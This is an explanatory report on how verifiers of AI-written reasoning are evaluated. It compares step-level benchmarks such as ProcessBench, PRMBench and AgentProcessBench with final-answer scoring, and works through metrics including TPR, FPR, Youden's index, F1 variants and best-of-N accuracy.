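# Measuring verifiers of AI reasoning: step-level accuracy, final-answer accuracy and the errors each reveals

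## What is a verifier, and what counts as an error?

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a worked solution to a problem is right. Language models now write solutions in mathematics, science and programming far faster than people can read them, so other software does much of the checking. A verifier may check only the final answer or every step leading to it, and may return either an accept or reject verdict or a score between 0 and 1. Researchers commonly evaluate verifiers by testing whether they judge each step correctly or whether their verdicts lead to correct final answers. The two tests often give different results, largely because they define an error differently.

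Take a small problem. Rosa has 50 dollars and buys three books at 12 dollars each. How much is left? The right answer is 14 dollars. Suppose a model writes this:

1. Three books cost 3 × 12 = 34 dollars.
2. Rosa has 50 − 34 = 14 dollars left.

Both lines are wrong, because 3 × 12 is 36, not 34, and 50 − 34 is 16, not 14. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer of 14 is correct. A program that compares the final answer with an answer key accepts this solution, but a teacher checking each step would not.

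### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is an answer checker, a program (or sometimes a model) that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which mean the same thing, though a simple rule would not match them.

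For computer code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected output. The common error here is the opposite one, accepting a wrong program because it passes every test that somebody thought to write. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, cut measured pass rates by up to 29 percent. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem.

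Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept invalid solutions or reject valid ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its family. Tests that models write for themselves support this. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write pass-or-fail programs for 222 tasks in tool use and software repair. Every model's programs rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. One program, written by GPT-6-astra, rejected all nine valid solutions to a banking task because its list of allowed operations omitted a permitted read-only query.

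When there is no answer key or test, the verifier has to be a model that reads the solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an early one at OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, the system again wrote 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest predicted chance of being right. This helped about as much as making the solving model 30 times larger. A verifier that gives one score to a whole solution, and usually learns from final answers, is now called an outcome reward model (ORM). Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so the training data labels some flawed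 solutions as right.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared an outcome reward model (ORM), trained on whether final answers were correct, with a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step. For the PRM's labels, human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. When each verifier chose among samples from the same solver, the final answers were wrong about equally often, 14.8 percent of the time with the ORM and 14.1 percent with the PRM. But the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, and with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. A model trained on outcome labels may therefore learn to predict something other than the outcome. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier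 than working out the answer, and cautioned that the effect might be specific to this kind of problem.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a difference between the two kinds of verifier on harder mathematics. They collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a PRM that solved 78.2 percent of a set of competition problems by picking among many sampled solutions. It beat the ORM, and its lead grew with the number of samples. They acknowledge that the two models' training sets were not comparable, but the PRM also won in a smaller experiment where only the type of label varied. Although the PRM learned from step labels, Lightman and colleagues graded it by the final answers of the solutions it picked.

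A critic model is a general language model prompted to find the errors in a solution. It needs no special training. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) compared critic models with PRMs on 3,400 test cases in which experts had located the first wrong step, if there was one. The distinction between the two has since become less clear. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2026) describes "generative" PRMs that write a critique of a step before they score it.

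### What people use verifiers for

Benchmarks use verifiers, mostly answer checkers and unit tests, to grade models. A verifier error there makes a model's score wrong but has no other effect.

Verifiers also choose among samples. A model often gives different answers when it attempts the same question many times, so the system needs a way to pick one. In best-of-N, the system samples N solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Majority voting returns the most common final answer, and it is the standard baseline because it uses no verifier. Weighted voting adds up the verifier's scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose five attempts at the book problem end in 14, 16, 16, 14 and 16, with verifier scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Majority voting returns 16, which is wrong. Best-of-5 returns 14, and so does weighted voting, because the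 scores for 14 total 1.2 and those for 16 total 0.9.

The ceiling on all such methods is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. A perfect verifier would reach it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a ceiling of 98.9 percent on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark for AI agents, after pooling the attempts of every system on the leaderboard. But the number depends on what counts as correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, checked solutions by hand and found that solutions that are right by luck inflate pass@N more than best-of-N, as one would expect, since one lucky solution among N is enough to count the problem as solved.

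The remaining use of a verifier is to provide rewards in training. The model writes solutions, the verifier gives each a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that got high rewards. The verifier's mistakes therefore affect what the model learns to do.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

In this report, a solution is sound if it has no wrong steps and flawed if it has at least one, whatever its final answer. Either kind can have a right or wrong final answer, so there are four categories of solution.

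| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right final answer** | Correct by either standard | Correct by its answer, incorrect by its reasoning |
| **Wrong final answer** | Almost empty | Incorrect by either standard |

The book problem with its two slips belongs in the top right cell. Uesato and colleagues give a real example, which they chose because it was bad. A model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. The share of right answers with a flaw in their reasoning ranges from a few percent on school arithmetic to about half on olympiad problems in ProcessBench.

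The bottom left cell is for solutions whose steps are all correct but whose final answer is marked wrong. Correct steps should lead to a correct answer, so when a solution lands there, the answer key may be wrong. Such cases made up under 1 percent of those the ProcessBench annotators saw, mostly on olympiad-level problems, and Zheng and colleagues discarded them. Answer keys are less reliable on very hard questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. They dropped one question on metal fatigue because its key assumed ten million load cycles, when one million is an equally standard choice. After such corrections and exclusions, their 237 solutions by 2026 models all fell into the other three cells: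 130 sound with right answers, 24 flawed with right answers and 83 with wrong answers.

The line between "sound" and "flawed" depends partly on labelling rules, which differ between datasets. Some solutions skip a derivation but make no false claim. Wang and colleagues treat a leap to the answer without justification as an error, and ProcessBench counts missing justifications if they affect the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues do not call a step false merely because its support is incomplete. They are stricter about minor errors, however, and record the first false claim even if it does no harm later, whereas Wang and colleagues let annotators overlook minor errors that do not affect the final answer. Some solutions would therefore change cells if they were labelled under another dataset's rules.

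Labellers also agree less about reasoning than about answers. Yeadon and colleagues labelled their solutions twice, once with physicists and once through a structured debate between two language models. The two sets of labels matched 95.6 percent of the time on the final answer, but only 79.3 percent on whether the reasoning contained an error.

### Counting the errors

Once the standard is fixed, every verdict falls into one of four classes. If acceptance is the positive verdict, a true positive is a correct solution that the verifier accepts, a false positive is an incorrect solution it accepts, a false negative is a correct solution it rejects, and a true negative is an incorrect solution it rejects. A confusion matrix shows the count for each class. A verifier that returns a score also needs a threshold, and solutions that score at or above it count as accepted. Moving the threshold can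 change all four counts, and a ROC curve shows how the true positive and false positive rates change with it.

Four summaries of these counts come up again and again:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts.
- Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct.
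- Youden's index, J, is TPR minus FPR.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the first three in the same way and explains precision in practical terms. If a system samples solutions until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on tries, the chance that the accepted solution is correct approaches the verifier's precision.

Youden's index, J, was introduced in 1950 for medical testing. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its J is 0. J is also 0 for a verifier that rejects everything or flips a coin. A J below 0 means that the verifier accepts incorrect solutions at a higher rate than correct ones. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary on diagnostic tests, calls a test with a negative J misleading. Recent work on verifiers also uses the index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026)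 applies it to verifiers that supply rewards, where the sign of J determines whether good solutions receive higher rewards than bad ones on average. The main score in VerifierBench is equivalent to J as a percentage if every program returns a verdict. The best of the 19 models in the main comparison scored 62.1.

These numbers mean little unless the reader knows what counts as "correct". Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions and verifier A judges them all.

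| Group | Solutions | A accepts | A rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Flawed, right answer | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Flawed, wrong answer | 500 | 50 | 450 |

Verifier A accepts 440 of the 500 solutions with right final answers and 50 of the 500 with wrong ones, so its TPR is 0.88 and its FPR is 0.10 when scored against final answers. Scoring the same verdicts against the reasoning gives different rates. A accepts 360 of the 400 sound solutions, for a TPR of 0.90. It also accepts 130 of the 600 flawed solutions (80 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones), for an FPR of 0.217.

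| | Against answers | Against reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 440 | 360 |
| False positives | 50 | 130 |
| False negatives | 60 | 40 |
| True negatives | 450 | 470 |
| TPR | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.217 |
| Precision | 0.898 | 0.735 |
| J | 0.78 | 0.683 |

Verifier A's false positive rate has more than doubled because the definition of an error changed, while all of its verdicts stayed the same. The whole increase comes from the 100 flawed solutions with right answers. The 80 that A accepts change from true positives to false positives, and the 20 that it rejects change from false negatives to true negatives.

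Cases like those 20 occur in practice. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes a hand check of 90 "false negatives" from a model that judges solutions step by step. In some, the model had flagged a correct step, which is a mistake by any standard. In others, the model had correctly flagged faulty reasoning, but its judgment was counted as wrong because the final answer happened to be right.

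### The same words for different things

Terminology varies across papers on verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all use "false positive" for a solution with a right answer and flawed reasoning, whether or not any model verifier accepted it. This usage makes sense if the answer checker is the verifier and sound reasoning is the standard, because the checker then accepts a flawed solution. Gupta and Joshi call such a solution a false positive only if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, and otherwise count it as correct.

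The denominators vary as well. Wang and colleagues define their "false positive rate" as the share of solutions with right answers that are flawed. For the 1,000 solutions above, that is 100/500, or 20 percent, regardless of verifier A's verdicts. This rate equals one minus the precision of a faultless answer checker, measured against reasoning. The same checker's FPR would be 100/600, or 16.7 percent, because its denominator is all flawed solutions. The "trace error rate" of Uesato and colleagues has the same denominator as Wang and colleagues' rate, and a less confusing name.

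Other researchers treat the error as the positive class, as doctors do with a disease. Yeadon and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of flawed solutions that a model flags, and specificity as the share of sound solutions that it leaves alone. By these definitions, verifier A has a sensitivity of 470/600, or 0.783, which is one minus its FPR against reasoning, and a specificity of 0.90, which is its TPR. J is 0.683 under either convention, but precision changes. It was 0.735 when it meant the share of accepted solutions that are sound, and it becomes 470/510, or 0.92, when it means the share of rejected solutions that are flawed. The usual F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found, also changes. Wang and colleagues compute theirs with flawed solutions as the positive class.

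## How is a verifier scored on individual steps?

To score a verifier on individual steps, researchers need solutions in which people have marked the errors. They can then score it even on written proofs, which have no final answer to check. Some benchmarks test whether the verifier finds the first error in a solution, and others test its verdict on every step. ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, tests for the first error, and later benchmarks have copied its task and scoring method.

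### Finding the first error

Each of the 3,400 test cases in ProcessBench contains a mathematics problem and a solution cut into steps, numbered from 0. The verifier must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. For the book problem with its two slips, the correct output would be 0, because the first step is wrong. Critic models receive these instructions in a prompt and end their critique with a number. PRMs judge each step, so Zheng and colleagues used the first step that a PRM marked as wrong as its answer. For PRMs that return only scores, they first set a threshold for counting a step as wrong.

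One of the test cases shows why scoring stops at the first error. The problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Step 2 then turns cos 208° into cos(−28°) using the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the sign should flip. Step 3 rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°, which is valid because cosine is an even function. Step 3 is therefore correct if judged by itself, but arguably incorrect as part of the solution, since the angle should never have been −28°. This ambiguity doesn't affect the first error, because every step before it is right.

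### Cutting and labelling the solutions

The problems come from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both largely olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Models usually put a blank line between steps, but some do so after every short sentence while others pack several inferences into one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones where a logical step ended. The model also altered the text in under 0.5 percent of cases, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

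How a solution is divided into steps affects how hard the task is. A verifier that picks an output at random has one chance in six of being right on a five-step solution and one in eleven on a ten-step solution.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam for the job. They still hesitated over olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They lost about 30 percent of their solutions during annotation.

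Annotators found it easier to agree that a solution had no error than to agree on where an error was. Among the solutions kept in ProcessBench, the first three annotators all agreed on 95.9 percent of the error-free GSM8K solutions but on only 47.8 percent of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include especially hard problems. ProcessBench scores therefore measure how well a verifier finds errors that experts can agree on, and they would probably be lower if the benchmark included the disputed solutions.

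Another option is to keep disputed steps and label them as disputed. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had specialists review every sentence of 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The team labelled a sentence "ambiguous" if only one reviewer objected to it, which was the case for 890 of 4,843 sentences (18 percent). A researcher can then score a verifier with and without those sentences to see how much they change the result.

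### The ProcessBench F1 and what it hides

Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies. Accuracy on flawed solutions is the share for which the verifier names exactly the step that the experts marked. Accuracy on sound solutions is the share for which it returns −1. The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed × accuracy on sound) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on sound)

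This F1 score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, not of precision and recall as in the usual F1. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers. A verifier that always returns −1, meaning no error, has an accuracy of 100 on sound solutions and 0 on flawed ones. The ordinary average is 50, but the F1 is 0. A verifier that finds an error in every solution also gets 0.

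The formula treats the two accuracies alike, however, so the score cannot show which of them is low. Here are two general models that Zheng and colleagues used as critics, with their results on Omni-MATH in percent:

| Critic model | Accuracy on flawed | Accuracy on sound | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.9 | 98.3 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B seems to return −1 (no error) for almost every solution, while Llama-3.1-8B rejects almost every solution. Used as filters, Qwen would let through most flawed solutions and Llama would discard most correct ones, yet their scores are nearly equal. Llama's 32 percent on flawed solutions also overstates how well it locates errors. Many of the errors in Omni-MATH solutions fall in steps 1 to 5, so a model that always names an early step will sometimes be right by luck.

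These figures come from a majority vote over eight outputs per solution. When Zheng and colleagues instead used greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single output and always picks the most likely next token, Llama's F1 rose from 1.6 to 12.6, while the F1 of QwQ-32B-Preview, the best open model they tested, fell from 61.3 to 34.6.

The same problem affects better verifiers, and it can make a trade-off look like progress. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, trained a new version of a PRM that Zheng and colleagues had built, using the same base model and human-labelled dataset. The original classified steps as correct or incorrect, with "neutral" steps counted as correct. The new version kept "neutral" as a separate grade and learned to predict a number. On Omni-MATH, F1 rose from 44.3 to 53.2. Accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 29.8 to 49.7 percent,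 but accuracy on sound ones fell from 86.1 to 57.3 percent, so the new version rejects about three times as many sound solutions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to reject a sound solution, which F1 does not measure.

### Right verdict, wrong step

Accuracy on sound solutions is the true positive rate, where a positive is a solution with sound reasoning. Accuracy on flawed solutions is usually lower than one minus the false positive rate, because the verifier has to name the exact step of the first error. It can fail by returning −1, which accepts the flawed solution, or by naming a step before or after the first error, which rejects the solution but puts the error in the wrong place.

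Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *LSR-BEN* to separate some of these failures. Their benchmark has 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic, and uses the same task and the same F1 as ProcessBench. They discarded only about 15 percent of their solutions, partly because annotators who disagreed could read each other's reasons and change their labels, and partly because only two of the three labels had to match. For flawed solutions, they report how often a verifier flagged a step before the first error, and how often it flagged a later step or none. In the rest, it flagged the right step.

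| Verifier | Right step (%) | Too early (%) | Missed or too late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.3 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.7 | 16.6 | 56.7 |

GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 40.2 percent on flawed solutions, which sounds as if it accepts most of them. In fact it rejected at least 81.9 percent, because an alarm at the wrong step is still a rejection. Its false positive rate for whole solutions is therefore at most 18.1 percent, the lowest upper bound in the table. (Sun and colleagues use the terms the other way round. They call an early alarm a false positive and a missed error a false negative.)

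A verifier that flags a correct step before the first error reaches the right verdict on the solution for a wrong reason, and it is likely to object to correct steps in sound solutions too. GPT-5.5 failed to accept between 25 and 44 percent of the sound solutions in LSR-Ben, depending on the subject. Requiring the exact step denies credit for these early alarms, though there is a case for counting them as successes if the verifier's only job is to accept or reject whole solutions. The resulting score also combines mistakes with quite different consequences, which is a good reason to publish the breakdown as well.

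A verifier can find the right step without understanding the error. Recchia and colleagues argue that tests of oversight should also check whether a judge has identified the real problem, so their datasets include descriptions of the errors. The full version of MR-Ben, another benchmark that Pisano and Navigli used, requires an explanation and a correction. Pisano and Navigli had to leave that part out because their PRMs return only numbers.

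### Labelling every step

A first-error benchmark doesn't measure how a verifier judges the steps after the first error. This matters if the verifier will supply a reward for each step in training. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled all 83,456 steps across the 6,216 problems in *PRMBENCH*. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which about two are wrong.

Song and colleagues built the benchmark by having GPT-4o plant errors in solutions that human labellers had found entirely correct. Each rewrite introduced a particular kind of mistake, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and found more than 92 percent of the changes correct and reasonable. Planting errors makes it easy to report results for each kind of mistake, but planted errors may not resemble the ones in ProcessBench, which models made by themselves.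 Song and colleagues also define errors more broadly, counting a redundant step as one even if it is true and does not affect the answer.

Labelling every step also raises the same problem as step 3 in the cosine example. In one PRMBench solution, the task is to multiply some sines, but the solution switches to a formula for adding them. Song and colleagues label eight consecutive steps as wrong. One is a correct statement of the addition formula, and another is the true statement that this detour doesn't help with the original product. A version of Gemini 2.0 gave both steps the highest possible score, and the benchmark counts both verdicts as mistakes.

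The overall score, PRMScore, combines two F1 scores of the usual kind. One treats correct steps as the positive class and the other treats wrong steps as the positive class. If TP, FP, FN and TN are the counts of true and false positives and negatives, with acceptance as the positive verdict, then:

F1 on correct steps = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 on wrong steps = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

PRMScore = the average of the two

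Song and colleagues' formula allows unequal weights, but Pisano and Navigli describe it as an unweighted average, and the published scores are consistent with that description.

ReasonEval-7B, a PRM, accepted 95.5 percent of the correct steps and caught 21.2 percent of the wrong ones. In 1,000 steps with roughly PRMBench's proportions, 840 would be correct and 160 wrong. The verifier would accept 802 of the correct steps and 126 of the wrong ones, and reject the rest. Its F1 would be 0.907 on correct steps and 0.293 on wrong ones, and the average of 0.600 matches the PRMScore of 60.0 that Song and colleagues report. A verifier that misses almost four out of five wrong steps can thus get a respectable-looking 60, because correct steps are common and it accepts nearly all of them. ProcessBench would instead take the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is only 34.7. GPT-4o caught 58.2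 percent of the wrong steps, nearly three times as many, and accepted 82.9 percent of the correct ones, but its PRMScore of 66.8 was only 6.8 points higher.

A verifier that is good at finding the first error can be bad at judging every step. *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on both tasks, using problems that include images. Random guessing scores 9.1 on finding the first error and 50.0 on judging every step, so the models' rankings can be compared across the two tasks but their scores cannot. InternVL2.5-38B ranked first of the 12 at finding the first error, with 55.3, and last at judging every step, with 28.2, well below guessing. These models are now old, but the result is still a reason not to use one score as a stand-in for the other.

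### Steps taken by agents

An AI agent calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, and some of its actions can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong person or deleting a file that somebody needed. In those cases, finding out afterwards that the run failed is little help. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models, on tasks ranging from web research to customer service.

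Fan and colleagues used three labels because right and wrong were not enough for this kind of work. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. It gets 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little, for example when the agent opens a valid web address and the page turns out to be missing. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Under this rule, step 3 of the cosine solution would count as wrong.

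Two annotators labelled each run and agreed on 89.1 percent of the steps. They could see labels from three language models while they worked, which might have swayed them. To check this, Fan and colleagues had other annotators relabel 100 runs without seeing the models' labels, and the new labels matched the original ones on 84.1 percent of steps. That is only five points lower, so any bias from the models' labels is probably modest.

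The benchmark has two scores. Step accuracy is the share of all steps that the verifier labels correctly. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which it finds the first −1, or correctly finds none. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in the second step of a ten-step run, and every later step depends on it. A verifier that notices no mistake until the fourth step, and marks every step from there as wrong, labels eight of the ten steps correctly but misses the first error. Long runs can inflate step accuracy in this way, and they also count for more in it because they contain more steps.

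Across 20 models, step accuracy and first-error accuracy have a correlation of 0.90, but they agree less closely among strong models. Of the nine models that Fan and colleagues accessed through an API, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning off ranked second in step accuracy (78.3 percent) and last in first-error accuracy (55.0 percent). With extended reasoning on, it ranked first in both (81.6 and 65.8 percent).

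Neither score separates flawed runs from sound ones, but Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two leading models, one proprietary and one open. Both models gave +1 too readily. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often mistook for correct ones. This is understandable, since it may only become clear later whether a search was worthwhile.

### Scores in 2026

On ProcessBench, Sun and colleagues measured an average F1 of 83.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 72.7 for GPT-5.5, both with extended reasoning off. Turning extended reasoning on raised the scores to 84.4 and 80.1. The best process reward model (PRM) in their comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3. Both general models already have successors.

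None of these results beats the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues recorded in 2024 for o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that is now out of date. This doesn't show that models have become worse at finding errors, because the two teams ran separate evaluations. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong, particularly on the hardest problems, which would lower even a perfect verifier's score. Newer models may also lose points on this test by being stricter than the annotators, as GPT-5.5's tendency to flag errors early on LSR-Ben suggests.

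Outside mathematics, scores are much lower. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 63.8 over the nine subjects in LSR-Ben with extended reasoning off, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 37.4. The following results from Sun and colleagues and from Pisano and Navigli include both accuracies, in percent:

| Verifier | Test set | Accuracy on flawed | Accuracy on sound | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | ProcessBench, MATH | 68.0 | 90.4 | 77.6 |
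| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | 55.2 | 83.0 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | LSR-Ben, physics | 34.1 | 85.4 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | LSR-Ben, physics | 41.3 | 72.8 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | LSR-Ben, physics | 54.7 | 88.3 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | LSR-Ben, deduction | 37.3 | 68.5 | 48.3 |

Accuracy is lower on flawed solutions than on sound ones in every row. Part of the gap is because a verifier can handle any sound solution by returning −1 but has to pick out one step among many in a flawed one. But the PRMs also miss many errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B missed the first error, or flagged a later step, in 72.5 percent of the LSR-Ben solutions whose first error was a false piece of outside knowledge. GPT-5.5 did so in 15.5 percent of them.

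PRMBench results show the same weakness. Pisano and Navigli further trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on planning puzzles, for which a program can label every step correctly. Its PRMScore rose from 65.5 to 67.5. Human volunteers scored 83.8 when Song and colleagues tested them on a sample. The model's 67.5 combines an F1 of 90.9 on correct steps with an F1 of 44.2 on wrong ones.

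## What does scoring by the final answer measure, and what does it miss?

Step labels are expensive, and ProcessBench needed at least three experts to label each solution. Problems usually come with an answer key for the final answer, so a researcher can test a verifier on thousands of them without hiring anyone. One test compares the verifier's verdict on each solution with whether the final answer is right. Another has the verifier choose among several solutions to the same problem and counts how often the chosen solution has the right answer.

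### Agreement with the answer key

Agreement is the share of solutions that the verifier accepts when the final answer is right or rejects when it is wrong. Verifier A, from the earlier example, accepted 440 of the 500 solutions with right answers and rejected 450 of the 500 with wrong ones, so it agreed with the answer key on 890 of 1,000 solutions, or 89 percent.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so researchers have to combine its scores into one for the whole solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, multiplied the step scores together, as Lightman and colleagues had done. One very low step score then gives the whole solution a low score, but each additional step scored below 1 lowers the product too. Ten steps that score 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36.

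Agreement with the key measures how well a verifier predicts whether the answer is correct, which differs slightly from how well it checks reasoning. In the example, a verifier that judged reasoning perfectly would accept the 400 sound solutions and reject the other 600, including 100 with right answers. It would agree with the key 90 percent of the time, only one percentage point more than verifier A, which accepts 130 flawed solutions. A program that ignored the reasoning, solved each problem correctly itself and compared answers would agree 100 percent of the time.

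Scoring by the final answer penalises a verifier for rejecting flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer, so a good judge of reasoning scores worse as such solutions become more common. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, only 241 of the 500 solutions with right answers were sound. A verifier that judged the reasoning in all 500 correctly would accept only those 241, giving it a true positive rate (TPR) of 48.2 percent against the answer key.

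### Best-of-N accuracy

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems where the solution the verifier scores highest has the right final answer. It measures whether a verifier leads to better answers, which is something people want from it. It needs no threshold because only the order of the scores matters.

Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, on seven benchmarks. They compared three PRMs. One learned from human step labels. The other two learned from Monte Carlo step labels, which come from having a model continue the solution several times from a given step and checking how often it reaches the right answer. The "hard" version of these labels counts a step as correct if any of eight continuations succeeds, and the "soft" version uses the share that succeed. The results, in percent, were:

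| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@8 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 59.6 | 74.7 |
| Majority voting | 96.7 | 87.1 | 44.4 | 66.2 |
| PRM, human labels | 96.9 | 86.9 | 44.0 | 64.9 |
| PRM, hard Monte Carlo labels | 96.8 | 87.3 | 43.7 | 65.5 |
| PRM, soft Monte Carlo labels | 96.8 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 64.4 |

Here pass@8 is the ceiling and majority voting is the baseline. All three PRMs averaged slightly below the baseline. A verifier that scored at random would return a random sample, so it would do as well as the generator (the model that writes the solutions) does on a single attempt.

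The gap between majority voting and pass@N limits how much a verifier can improve on majority voting in this test. On GSM8K the gap is 1.4 points, so even a perfect verifier would gain little. On OlympiadBench it is 15.2 points. The three PRMs' average scores on the test are within 1.1 points of one another, although their average F1 scores on ProcessBench range from 40.2 to 56.5.

Best-of-N accuracy also depends on the generator and on N. Suppose that every sample has the same chance of being right and that verifier A, with its TPR of 0.88 and FPR of 0.10 against answers, chooses at random among the samples it accepts. If it accepts none, it chooses at random among all of them. Its accuracy, in percent, would be:

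| Chance that one sample is right | pass@8 | Best-of-8 | pass@64 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 39 | 99.9 | 49 |
| 50 | 99.6 | 89 | 100 | 90 |
| 90 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 |

The same verifier scores anywhere from 39 to 99. With the weakest generator, going from 8 samples to 64 adds 10 points to best-of-N and 43 to pass@N, so the verifier appears to fall further short of the highest possible score even though it hasn't changed. Best-of-N levels off here because it approaches the verifier's precision, which is 49 percent when only one sample in ten is right. Real problems differ in difficulty and real verifiers don't make errors at a constant rate, so actual curves are less regular. But Zheng and colleagues gave the same dependence on the generator as a reason for building ProcessBench. Two best-of-N scores are comparable only if they come from the same problems, generator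 and N, and preferably from the same samples.

Best-of-N also counts a success when the verifier picks a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue that this inflates the scores of PRMs that do not penalize such solutions. Wang and colleagues found that these solutions inflate pass@N even more. When they counted only solutions that passed a check by hand, the gap between pass@N and best-of-N shrank on AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students. So for some problems where the verifier seemed to have missed a correct solution, no sample had both a right answer and acceptable reasoning.

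### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

Among ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5 percent on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models that are now at least two years old. This share rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was notably worse than the rest. The true shares may be higher, because ProcessBench leaves out disputed solutions and annotators disagreed more about flawed ones.

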